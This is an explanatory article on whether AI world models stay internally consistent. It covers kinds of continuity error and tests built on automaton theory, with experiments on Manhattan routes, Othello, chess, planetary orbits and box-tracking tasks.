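# Internal consistency of simulated world states in AI systems

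## What it means for a simulated world to be consistent

An AI system that simulates an environment is internally consistent if everything it produces about one scenario could be true together under that scenario's rules. Several kinds of system simulate environments. A language model continuing a story has to keep people and objects where the story put them, and a video model that lets a user walk down a generated street should show the same street when the user turns around. A robot's planner may predict where a cup will end up before the arm pushes it.

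The idea that a mind or machine uses an internal model of its surroundings goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 of a "small-scale model" of reality on which an organism tries out its options. According to Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, early AI programs used hand-built models, such as the toy-block world of SHRDLU in the late 1960s. A programmer who builds a model by hand can see what it contains. Current systems learn their models from data, and researchers disagree about what the term "world model" covers. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) notes that some reserve it for a separate component that computes the results of actions, while others include predictive regularities spread through a network. In the broad sense, which covers both, a world model is the part of a system, or the whole system,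 that predicts how an environment responds to actions or how it unfolds.

### A key, a box and two rooms

Take a short text. Ana is in the kitchen, where a brass key lies on the table. A door leads to the study, where there is a locked box with something in it. Only the brass key opens the box. Ana takes the key, walks into the study and unlocks the box. The same story as a table of facts:

| Moment | Event just before | Ana | Key | Box |
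|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | kitchen | kitchen table | study, locked |
| 1 | Ana takes the key | kitchen | Ana's hand | study, locked |
| 2 | Ana walks through the door | study | Ana's hand | study, locked |
| 3 | Ana turns the key in the lock | study | Ana's hand | study, unlocked |

Each row is a world state, meaning everything true of the environment at one moment that affects what can happen next. The colour of the table has no column because nothing depends on it. The contents of the box should have a column, but they don't appear in the text. A transition rule determines the next row from the current row and an event. Here the rules are that Ana can take only what is in the room with her, whatever she holds moves with her, the brass key opens the lock, and anything an event does not affect stays the same.

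An observation is what shows of the state from a particular point of view, usually only part of it. Ana cannot see the box from the kitchen, and even in the study a closed box looks the same locked or unlocked. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) writes that the next state s′ follows p(s′ | s, a), where s is the present state and a the action, and that the observation o follows p(o | s). A learned model receives only observations and actions, so the internal state it builds from them need not match the true state item by item.

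In a rollout, a model predicts several steps in sequence, and each prediction becomes input to the next step. Good single steps do not guarantee a good rollout, so *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for a simulator that it does not set for a one-step predictor. The simulator's rollouts must stay usable over many steps, change in the right direction when an action changes (if Ana leaves the key behind, the box stays shut), and respect the laws of the domain. A model can meet any one of these conditions and fail another.

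### The models and how researchers look inside them

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The model's context is all the tokens it receives as input, including its own earlier output. Most language models are transformers, networks that pass every token through a stack of layers and, at each layer, mix in information from earlier tokens. The intermediate numbers that the layers compute are called activations. If a transformer holds the fact that Ana has the key anywhere other than in the text, it holds that fact in its activations.

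To find out whether a model's activations encode where a key is in a story, researchers use a probe, a small classifier. They run the model on many stories in which they know the key's location, record the activations, train the probe to predict the location from them, and test it on new stories. The probe has to be simple because, as *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (Mitchell, 2025) explains, a powerful one could work out the location itself, even if the activations held only a compressed copy of the text.

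Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning becomes part of the context, so a note that the key is now in the study remains available as text. A video generator produces frames instead of words, guided by a written prompt, earlier frames and, in interactive versions, the user's actions. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) contrasts game engines, which store the position of every object, with learned video models, which must reconstruct the state from the frames they have already generated.

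### Five ways to fail

The most obvious failure of consistency is a contradiction about a single moment, as when a story puts a key in Ana's hand at moment 2 and, a line later, has it still on the kitchen table at that same moment. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) formally defines this kind of error, drawing on the philosopher David Lewis's work on truth in fiction. Let F be the set of propositions true in a story. A proposition φ in F is a continuity error if the rest of F implies that φ is false. Because contradictions are seldom stated outright as "P and not P", the definition also allows a reader's background beliefs as premises. In Ana's story, the reader supplies the unstated premise that a key can't be in two places at once.

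A causeless change is an inconsistency between two moments. The box is locked at moment 1 and open at moment 2, though Ana has only walked through a door. Each state is possible by itself, but no rule leads from one to the other. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists "causeless effects" among 19 types of error checked for in long stories by 21 systems, most of them from 2025. Across all types, the best system, GPT-5 with reasoning, made 0.113 errors per 10,000 words, or about one in 88,000 words, and the worst, LongAlign-13B from 2024, made 3.66 per 10,000. Errors of factual detail and of timeline and plot were the most common. Another language model, o4-mini, counted the errors, so the figures include only those it detected.

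Two histories can also lead to the same state. Ana might look into the study first, come back for the key and go in again. She would still reach the state in the row for moment 2, and because a transition rule depends only on the current state, the same things can happen next. Suppose that in a model's simulation the lock opens after the direct route but jams after the detour. Someone reading either run alone might accept it, because locks sometimes jam. Only a comparison of the two runs shows that the model has made the lock's behavior depend on Ana's route.

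The contents of the box allow a fourth kind of failure, an unsettled fact, in which a model contradicts its own answers without ever having settled what they describe. An author may leave the contents undecided. But if a user tells the model to decide privately what is inside and then asks questions, the answers must all fit one object, and they must fit the same object if the user rewinds and asks again. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with a similar game. In most games, the model eventually gave a set of answers that fitted no object on a list of 60, for example that the object was heavier than an elephant and later that it was lighter than a cat.

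Finally, a fact can leak from one scenario into another. Suppose the same system tells a second story, in which Ben has a box with no lock. If Ben cannot open it because he lacks a brass key, a fact from Ana's story has leaked into his. Chat assistants that store facts about a user between conversations can have a related fault that is easier to measure. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a set of stored facts and a question to which some of the facts were irrelevant, and found a median failure rate of 53 per cent. It used a search procedure to pick test cases that provoke the fault, so ordinary conversations should show it less often. Its measure also counts intrusions milder than a false fact in a story.

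### Consistency, faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is agreement between a simulated world state and the real environment or the stated facts. Plausibility is how natural the output looks to someone who examines it piece by piece. Ana's story can have any one of faithfulness, plausibility and internal consistency without the other two.

Suppose a run starts with the key hanging in mid-air in the study, and Ana walks in, takes it and opens the box. The run is consistent, because it breaks none of the four rules and everything in it could be true together. But it is hardly plausible, and it is unfaithful because the description put the key on the kitchen table.

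A simulated world can be faithful to its description yet inconsistent only if the description contradicts itself. Suppose a careless edit leaves the key on the kitchen table in one line and inside the locked box, at the same moment, in the next. A model that reproduces both lines agrees with every stated fact, but its world is visibly impossible. If the source is consistent, as a real room is, a completely faithful simulation is also consistent. However, a simulation can stay consistent over a long run while departing from reality.

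Plausibility alone is the most common of the three in practice. "Ana crosses the study and lifts the lid of the box, which nobody had locked. Then she fits the key, and at last the lock springs open." Either sentence could appear in a published story, but the second contradicts the first, and the first contradicts the description. Generated video has the same problem. In *Principia* (2026), six leading video generators all scored around 0.8 on tests of visual quality, but none scored above 0.45 on a measure of whether physical relations hold within a video. The two scales are not directly comparable, but the second measure uses only the generated video, without real footage, so it measures consistency, and a mismatch with a particular real scene cannot explain a low score.

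### What prediction training rewards

Pretraining adjusts a language model to maximize the sum of log p(next token | tokens so far) over a huge body of text. For a video model that predicts frame by frame, the next frame replaces the next token. Zhu notes that nobody designed next-token prediction to teach a model how environments behave, although the text is full of events and their consequences.

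No term in that sum compares two of the model's predictions with each other. The sum penalizes a contradiction only to the extent that it lowers the probability of the actual next token, and most tokens in a story about Ana do not depend on where the key is. During this training, the context is text from the data. In a rollout, it is the model's own output, including its mistakes, and the basic objective never scores predictions made from that output. The objective still rewards consistency. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a model with perfect next-token predictions, sampled one token at a time, would produce contradictory stories exactly as often as they appear in its training data.

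In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) tested how far short of this ideal the objective can leave a model. They built abstract worlds of 1,024 states in which actions obey a rule, such as "left" and "right" undoing each other. A network that had seen "left" lead from state 1 to state 2 could then infer that "right" leads from 2 to 1. They trained small networks on 95 per cent of the transitions and tested them on the rest, all of which followed from the training data and the rule. When the networks were trained to predict each next state given the previous states, they reproduced every transition they had seen but did no better than chance on the others. Larger networks and longer training did not help.

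The remedy was to hide the intermediate states. A network that must predict where two actions lead from a starting point has to keep track of the state in between. With the same paths as training data, average accuracy on unseen transitions rose to 96 per cent for three kinds of rule. It stayed at chance for a fourth kind, in which repeating an action a fixed number of times returns to the start. Accuracy was 95 per cent for consequences that needed one round of inference and 49 per cent for those that needed two, though training on longer hidden stretches closed most of that gap. In a simulated 3D house, the accuracy of image-predicting networks rose from about 50 per cent to 83 per cent on reversed moves and 93 per cent on moves in swapped order.

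These networks were small, and the test facts never appeared in training in any form. A large language model's training text states many facts repeatedly and in both directions, so its failure rate will be lower. The experiment does show that a model can fit next-state data perfectly and still miss what the data imply.

### Whether good prediction needs a coherent state

Some researchers expect that a network that predicts well enough will form a coherent state anyway. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network trained to predict the next word is thereby "learning a world model" (quoted in Mitchell 2025, *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*). The theory of optimal prediction makes this claim precise. An ideal observer of a process with hidden states assigns a probability to each state and updates these beliefs with every token. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry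 in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from such processes and recovered the ideal observer's beliefs from the activations by linear regression. In one process, different beliefs often imply the same next token, but the network still represented them differently. Distances between its internal representations matched distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). A model would need to preserve such distinctions to follow Ana's story, where the key may not affect the next word but may determine a word twenty places later.

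Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an environment's transition probabilities can be estimated from the choices of an agent competent at many goals, each with up to n steps. For a transition of true probability P, the error is at most √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))), where δ is the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent. With P = 1/2, n = 51 and δ = 0, the maximum error is 0.1. They also prove that if an agent has only immediate goals, even perfect choices need not determine the transition probabilities at all. The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes in full, an assumption that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes. The agent may still be ignorant of rare transitions, and the theorem does not show that it stores the information in one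 usable place.

The opposing expectation is that many local rules can predict well with no coherent state behind them. One such rule is "if Ana takes the key, Ana has the key", which works until she puts the key down. Mitchell describes evidence that networks trained on the board game Othello combine many rules of this sort, some of which contradict each other, and still get the board right almost every time. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a model predicted the paths of planets accurately, but the forces it implied followed a nonsensical law. Quanta Magazine reports that a model that gave nearly perfect directions in Manhattan did far worse once researchers blocked 1 per cent of the streets. Even perfect accuracy is not enough to show that a system has a coherent model of the world. A look-up table of move sequences would predict every position in tic-tac-toe, but in *What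 Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) see no use in saying that the table has a model of the game.

Both sides expect low error on ordinary text, and they disagree mainly about histories that reach a familiar state by an unusual route. If two histories end in the same state, the true probabilities of everything that follows are the same, so an exactly optimal predictor must treat them alike. Trained models are only nearly optimal, and only on average over the training data. A history that rarely occurs in the data barely affects the training score, so a model that relies on a patchwork of rules can get such histories wrong and still score almost as well.

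## Testing whether a model has learned one coherent world

A coherent model must treat histories that end in the same state alike, and it must allow different futures after histories that end in different states. Researchers who know the true rules of an environment can check both conditions from a model's outputs, without looking at its activations. Most of this work uses games and street maps, because their rules are exact.

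### States and their futures

The usual formal description of an environment like Ana's two rooms is a finite automaton. It has a finite set of states, a starting state, a finite list of actions, and a transition rule δ(q, a) that gives exactly one next state for each state q and action a. An illegal action leads to a reject state that no later action can leave, and a sequence of actions is valid if it never reaches that state.

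A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode published in the late 1950s gives a test for whether two states of an automaton are equivalent. They are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are valid from both. In an automaton with no redundant states, any two states therefore have some continuation that is valid from one and invalid from the other. Suppose Ana is in the kitchen holding the key, and the box in the study is either locked or unlocked. In both cases she can put the key down or walk through the door, so her possible next actions do not distinguish the two states. The two-action sequence "walk to the study, lift the lid" does, because it is valid only if the box is unlocked.

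Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built their tests on this theorem in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, which shaped most later work. They began with a weakness in the usual test, which checks whether a model's most probable next token is legal. A model has recovered the whole automaton if, after every history, it gives non-negligible probability to every legal token and no others, because a valid sequence is a chain of legal steps. But a model can come very close to this standard without tracking the state at all.

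Their example is a variant of Connect-4 with seven columns and n rows, in which players drop disks until the board is full. The state is the number of disks in each column, and the only illegal move is to drop a disk into a full column. Suppose a model ignores the game and gives every column a probability of 1/7. With 1,000 rows, each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 disks, so the share of states with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3 per cent. Every move is legal in those states, so the model scores over 99 per cent without any information about the board.

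Long continuations may be needed to expose a model's failure to distinguish two states. For one pair of boards studied by Vafa and colleagues, the shortest sequence that is legal on only one board has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both. They call the continuations valid from both states the interior. The boundary consists of the continuations that are valid from the first state and become invalid from the second only at their last step.

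### Compression and distinction

The sequence compression test uses pairs of histories that lead to the same state. For each pair, a program samples continuations from the model after the first history and checks whether the model also accepts them after the second. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every token a probability above a threshold ε, which was 0.01 in the main experiments. A pair fails if the model accepts any continuation after one history but rejects it after the other. Compression precision is the average share of pairs that pass.

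Sequence distinction takes histories s₁ and s₂ that lead to different states q₁ and q₂. Let T be the true boundary between the states and M the boundary that the model's own acceptances imply. The two scores are

- boundary precision: the share of M that really is valid from q₁ and invalid from q₂;
- boundary recall: the share of T that the model accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂.

Neither the compression score nor the distinction score is very informative without the other. For example, a Connect-4 model that accepts every continuation after every history passes every compression test, but its distinction recall is 0.

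### Directions without a map

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets and trained transformers on routes through it. Each training sequence consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and the training data included no map. One training set contained the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, another contained the shortest routes under 50 made-up traffic patterns, and the third contained random walks.

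| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location read by probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three networks score very well on the older measures, shown in the first two columns of scores. The first network also found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips. Yet it treated two ways of reaching the same intersection, with the same destination ahead, as equivalent only a tenth of the time. The random-walk network told different states apart almost perfectly but failed the compression test for half the states. It passed every time when the test used continuations of a single turn, so its faults appear only with longer continuations.

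The researchers drew a map of the city implied by 6,400 routes that the random-walk network generated. Their program kept the real intersections, used real streets wherever it could, and added a false street only when a route required one. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets, and 1,987 of the routes still did not fit. About a fifth of the routes contained an error. When the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the program drew a map much closer to the real one, which suggests that the network did not simply have a good map and make occasional mistakes in following it.

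Detours also made the networks' directions less reliable. At each turn, a program had a fixed probability of replacing the network's choice with another legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. Without detours, 99 per cent of the shortest-route network's trips were valid. This fell to 69 per cent when the detour probability was 1 per cent per turn, 8 per cent when it was 10 per cent, and zero when it was 50 per cent. The corresponding figures for the network trained with traffic were 96, 52, 3 and 0 per cent. For the random-walk network, 97 per cent of trips were still valid when the detour probability was 50 per cent, and 74 per cent when it was 75 per cent.

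### Othello boards and seating plans

These results seemed to clash with earlier evidence from the board game Othello. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict moves from move sequences alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that probes recovered the full board from the network's activations, and that when the researchers edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. The first probes were complex enough that they might have computed the board themselves, but later work found that a simple linear probe is enough if it labels squares "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models and recovered board features with up to 99 per cent accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled examples.

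Vafa and colleagues ran their tests on two of the original Othello networks. The one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall, so for this network the new tests match the probe results. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When random legal moves were substituted 10 per cent of the time, the first network completed 97 per cent of its games legally and the second 5 per cent. The older tests had rated the two about equally. A probe can show that the activations contain the board, but the network need not use it in every prediction. The shortest-route taxi network is similar, since a probe could read its location 91 per cent of the time.

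The same study tested eight general language models on seating puzzles with three people and three seats. Here a state is the set of seatings that fit every statement so far. The researchers gave a model two different sets of statements that left the same seatings possible, and asked after each whether some further statement could be true. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements left only one possible seating, but its compression precision was 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56. The 110-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 had the highest compression precision, at 0.53 according to the paper's table, though the paper's text gives the maximum as 40 per cent. No model's distinction recall exceeded 0.57.

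The compression score is stricter than it looks, because the researchers tried five further statements for each state and counted a single disagreement as a failure. If disagreements were independent, GPT-4's score of 0.21 would mean it contradicted itself on about 27 per cent of the statements, because 0.73⁵ is about 0.21. Random errors in 16 per cent of its answers would produce that much disagreement. The models reasoned in writing before each answer, with all the statements available, so the test can't distinguish an incoherent world state from an ordinary mistake in deduction.

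### Why aimless routes teach more

In the taxi and Othello experiments, the networks trained on random behavior were more coherent than those trained on purposeful behavior. This is likely because purposeful data do not show whether a missing move is impossible or just unhelpful. If no shortest route turns left at a certain corner, the street may not exist or may lead the wrong way, and next-token training does not reward a network for distinguishing the two. Random walks eventually take every legal turn and reach each corner by many routes. The random-walk set was also the largest, with 91 million sequences against 2.9 million for the shortest routes. Size alone is a poor explanation, though, because the traffic set was ten times as large as the shortest-route set, and the much larger network trained on it had even worse compression.

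In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained Gemma 2, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters, to write plans for stacking blocks and delivering packages. They compared models trained on equal numbers of different kinds of plans. They stopped each plan at a random step and checked whether the model gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one. Models trained on random walks did so in about 81 per cent of plans, and models trained on optimal plans in about 9 per cent. Models trained on random walks that never returned to an earlier state did so in only about 29 per cent, probably because forbidding returns removes some valid actions from the training data.

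Probes could separate valid from invalid actions almost perfectly using the models' activations, even in the models trained on optimal plans. Their activations encoded which actions were valid, but their output probabilities reflected which actions were worth taking. On problems with six blocks, one more than in training, these models reached the goal about 59 per cent of the time, while the models trained on ordinary random walks never did.

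### What the threshold decides

Emami and colleagues' result bears directly on the taxi scores. The compression and distinction tests assume that a model treats a turn as impossible if it gives that turn a probability below 0.01. But a model could represent a street correctly and still give the turn onto it a lower probability because it makes the route longer.

Vafa and colleagues repeated the tests with other thresholds. At ε = 0.1, the random-walk network's compression precision was 0.16. At one in a million it was 0.99, but distinction recall fell to 0.11 because the network accepted nearly everything. At one in ten thousand, compression precision was 0.79, distinction precision 1.00 and distinction recall 0.97, so the network was considerably more coherent than the headline figure of 0.50 suggests. The two shortest-route networks did badly at every threshold, and the ranking stayed the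 same under other definitions of acceptance.

The compression test can also mislead on the traffic routes. The traffic pattern stays the same throughout a route, so an early swerve around an avenue is evidence that the avenue is slow. An ideal predictor would use this evidence, so its probabilities would depend on the route so far as well as on the current corner and the destination. It could therefore fail the test even with a perfect map. Championship Othello has the same problem, because past moves are evidence of how the players choose. Random walks avoid it, because the earlier route adds no information once the corner, the destination and the number of turns so far are known, and the test compared histories of equal length. The random-walk network's failures are therefore the cleanest evidence of incoherence in the study, although their number depends on the threshold.

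The tests also require that the world be a finite automaton whose rules the researchers know, which Vafa and colleagues describe as the tests' main limitation. A street map can be modeled this way, but an ordinary novel has no list of possible states.

### Playing against the model

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid both the threshold and the restriction to finite automata. They ask only whether a model is sound, meaning that the move it chooses is legal after every valid history, even if it leaves out other legal moves. They chose this weaker goal because a result from 1967 implies that no learner can be sure of recovering a language exactly from samples alone, even when a finite automaton generates it. One counterexample is enough to refute soundness, without any statistics.

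The search for counterexamples used 24 chess networks of 86 million parameters each, which played against adversaries. The adversary plays white and makes only legal moves. The strongest version picks the move that leads the network to give the highest probability to a single illegal reply. Each network faced it from 1,000 different openings.

None of the 24 networks was sound. Those trained on the largest datasets made legal moves at least 99.75 per cent of the time in ordinary test games. But the strongest adversary forced an illegal move in 97 per cent of games against a network trained on 10 million random games. Against a network trained on 16 million human games from Lichess, it succeeded in 38 to 39 per cent of games when the openings came from the training data, and in 86 per cent when the games opened with 60 random legal moves. Many networks also failed abruptly after move 150,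 the length of the longest training games, although the rules for moving pieces do not change at that point.

Vafa and colleagues had used a milder adversary, which substitutes the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability. In chess, this adversary was about as effective as random moves, so detour tests probably understate how easily such networks fail.

Random training data did not have the same advantage in chess. Even after random openings, the Lichess network made fewer illegal moves under attack than the one trained on random games. But this test checks only the most probable move. A network trained on good play puts most of its probability on a few strong moves, which are nearly always legal, so it can pick a legal move without having learned which other moves are legal. The Lichess dataset was also larger.

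Balogh and Jelasity then asked whether the board that a probe reads from a network influences the network's moves. An adversary that tried to make the probe's board as wrong as possible was one of the weaker ones. When it did force an illegal move from the Lichess network, the move was also illegal on the probe's board about 81 per cent of the time, so a mistaken board does not explain those errors. Training a network to predict the board along with the next move hardly helped. These results seem to conflict with the Othello experiments, in which editing the internal board changed the moves. One difference is that the chess probes read the last layer, where the network has almost finished computing its move, so earlier layers might still use the board.

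### What carries over to a new task

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, the planetary-orbit study discussed earlier, shares three authors with the taxi study and tests how a model generalizes when it learns something new from a few examples. A physicist who thinks in terms of masses and distances will extend a handful of measurements differently from someone who has memorized curves. In an environment with finitely many states, the researchers gave each state a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the model further on 100 labelled histories. They repeated this 100 times with fresh labels. If the model organizes histories by state, it should give the same label to histories that lead to the same state, and its labels for histories that lead to different states should agree no more often than chance.

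In the orbit experiment, a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). It was then trained further to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Its force predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas fitted a different law to them in each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same program found Newton's law all five times when given predictions from a simple method with access to the true state. The poor predictions matter more than the strange formulas, because a program that must fit a formula to bad predictions will return something odd.

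In Othello, 99.9 per cent of the transformer's top moves were legal. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating histories with the same board alike, about the same as a network with no previous training (0.71). It scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, against 0.84 for that network. It was especially likely to treat different boards as the same if they had the same legal next moves. Models trained to reconstruct the board often made errors that left the legal moves unchanged. These networks seem to keep the part of the state that matters for the next move and represent the rest less accurately.

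Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure on orbits to how the experiment encoded positions. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so at the start of training the model treated neighbouring positions as no more related than distant ones. Even after training, a linear readout recovered the positions only roughly (R² of about 0.86), and a network needs accurate distances to represent an inverse-square law. They used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the training inputs to keep errors from building up. With a long stretch of past positions as input, the transformer learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they restricted the input to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newtonian force.

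So transformers can learn the law, given the right inputs. The reply also shows a limit of tests like the original one, which can only compare a model with a structure that the researchers picked in advance. A model that continues ellipses has a coherent account of a single planet's orbit, but it would fail a test for Newtonian forces. The remedy depends on prior knowledge too. Liu and colleagues shortened the input because they knew that Newton's law needs only the last two positions.

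### General-purpose language models

Most of these experiments used small networks trained on a single subject, and the seating puzzles used models from 2024 or earlier. There is less evidence on stronger general models. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* includes a small trial with three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five simulated solar systems, each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the size of the force at the rest. The prompt did not label these values as forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although models of this kind can state Newton's law on request. The trial therefore tested whether the models would recognize the law in unlabelled numbers, which is harder than applying it.

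Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, gave GPT-4o the moves of real chess games and asked it to write out the resulting board. They compared its board with the true one by the sequences of moves each allowed, an approach in the spirit of the Myhill–Nerode theorem. A random four-move sequence that was legal on GPT-4o's board was also legal on the real board about 60 per cent of the time for the shortest games, of five moves, but about 1.5 per cent of the time for the longest, of 50 moves. Even so, the model's own next move was almost always legal. Some of the decline may come from the difficulty of writing a board in standard notation, and Harang and colleagues warn that the results are sensitive to the prompt.

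Errors can be evidence of a coherent model. If a system places a city too far north, all its answers about the city should be wrong in the same direction, and its world would be consistent but inaccurate. Wolfram and Schein looked for this pattern in GPT-4o in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs* (2025). Its mistakes stayed the same when they rephrased a question or translated it into another language. But when they asked for the same information in a substantially different way, the answers often conflicted. Agreement between paraphrases is therefore weak evidence that a system's answers come from a single model of the world.

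Nobody appears to have published compression and distinction scores for the frontier models of 2026, but recent benchmarks test related abilities. *CivWorldBench* (2026) has eleven language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, predict events and the effects of interventions in simulated worlds with many agents. In *World Agent* (2026), eight models must update an explicit world state as a story unfolds. Their scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world, and every model was weakest at checking which events caused which. Researchers could rerun the seating test using only prompts, but three seats would probably be too few. A model that answers every question correctly passes automatically, so the puzzles would have to be hard enough for current models to make mistakes.

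## How language models track changing facts in a text

Many events in a novel change something the text has already mentioned, although a novel has no list of possible states. State tracking means working out the current state of a world from a sequence of changes. Researchers call the task entity tracking when a text describes the changes and they affect the people and objects in it. Researchers can test any language model on entity tracking, because they only have to ask it where things are.

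### The boxes task

Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced the best-known test in 2023. A short text lists the contents of seven boxes. Further sentences put objects into boxes, remove them, or move them from one box to another, and the model must then complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". Nobody in the text has false beliefs about the boxes, so there is only one set of facts to follow. A version with three boxes could run like this:

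| Sentence | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is in Box 0, the lamp is in Box 1, and the bell and the spoon are in Box 2. | coin | lamp | bell, spoon |
| Put the glove into Box 1. | coin | lamp, glove | bell, spoon |
| Remove the spoon from Box 2. | coin | lamp, glove | bell |
| Move the coin from Box 0 to Box 1. | empty | lamp, glove, coin | bell |

A system that tracks the boxes incrementally stores one row of this table at a time. It updates the row after each sentence and can then discard the sentence, because the latest row is enough to answer any question about the boxes.

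In retrieval on demand, the system keeps the text instead of rows and looks back for whatever is relevant when a question arrives. For Box 1, it finds that the lamp starts there, the glove goes in and the coin moves in. None of them is later removed, so the answer is lamp, glove and coin. A transformer can work this way because the whole text is still in its context when it reaches the question. Both methods give the same answer here, so researchers have to examine a model's activations to tell which one it uses.

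### Emptying a beaker from the inside

Early evidence favoured the view that language models track changing facts in an internal state. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) further trained two early transformers, BART and T5, on instructions for pouring, mixing and draining coloured liquids in seven beakers, and on transcripts of a text adventure game. They then trained a linear probe to read the current state of each beaker or game object from the models' activations.

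For T5, the probe was correct for 75.5 per cent of the beakers and 96.9 per cent of the game's objects and relations. Guessing that nothing had changed since the start would have scored 62.7 and 74.1 per cent. The probe recovered the complete state much less often, in 14.3 per cent of the beaker texts and 53.8 per cent of the game texts. It got an average of between one and two of the seven beakers wrong per text. If those errors were independent, it would get all seven right in about 14 per cent of texts (0.755⁷ ≈ 0.14), close to the observed rate.

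The researchers also changed the state directly. They took two texts with the same starting contents, one ending with an instruction to drain the first beaker and the other to drain the second. They copied the activations for the second beaker from the second text into the first text, to represent a situation neither text described, in which both beakers are empty. T5's next instruction made sense for two empty beakers 75 per cent of the time, compared with 38 and 29 per cent for the two unedited texts. The activations therefore influenced what the model wrote. Li and colleagues left open whether mistakes in the text come from mistakes in this internal state. Tests based on models' predictions were less encouraging, and *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) concluded that the models either lacked the world state or did not use it.

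The design of BART and T5 limits what these results imply about current models. The beaker probe decoded each beaker's final state from the activations for the words that first described it. Both networks process their input in both directions, so the activations for the first sentence can reflect the last. Most current language models process text only forwards, so an updated state would have to appear in the activations after the latest change.

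### Gathering the facts at the last word

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for such a state in the models Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The researchers trained probes on the activations at "the", the last token before the answer. For each of 100 possible objects, a global probe had to predict which box held the object, or that no box did. A local probe had to predict only whether the object was in the box mentioned in the question.

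If a model updates all the boxes as it reads, both kinds of probe should work. In CodeLlama, the global probes stayed below 30 per cent accuracy on objects mentioned in the text, where chance is about 12 per cent, while the local probes reached nearly 90 per cent, where chance is about 50 per cent. Llama showed the same pattern. When the model answered, its activations contained information about the contents of the box in question but little about the contents of the other boxes.

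Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant sentences in parallel at the last token. They could not read a box's updated contents from the models' representation of the sentence that changed it. They also found traces of the earlier contents in about the same layers as the final contents. If the models worked through the changes layer by layer after reading the question, the earlier contents should be easiest to read in earlier layers. The small models in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), trained on sequences of rearrangements, did combine the changes layer by layer. Tang and colleagues suspect that the boxes task makes this unnecessary because every operation names the object it affects.

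CodeLlama's performance is the weakest part of this evidence. In the prompt format used for the probes, it listed the exact contents of a non-empty box only 2 to 29 per cent of the time, depending on the number of changes, so it is not surprising that it has no complete record of the boxes. Llama is the better test. With two worked examples in the prompt, it was right 91 per cent of the time after one change to the box and 57 per cent after seven. But the researchers probed it without those examples, and its accuracy was then 26 to 56 per cent. A linear probe can also miss a state that the network stores in an unexpected form, as happened in the early Othello research.

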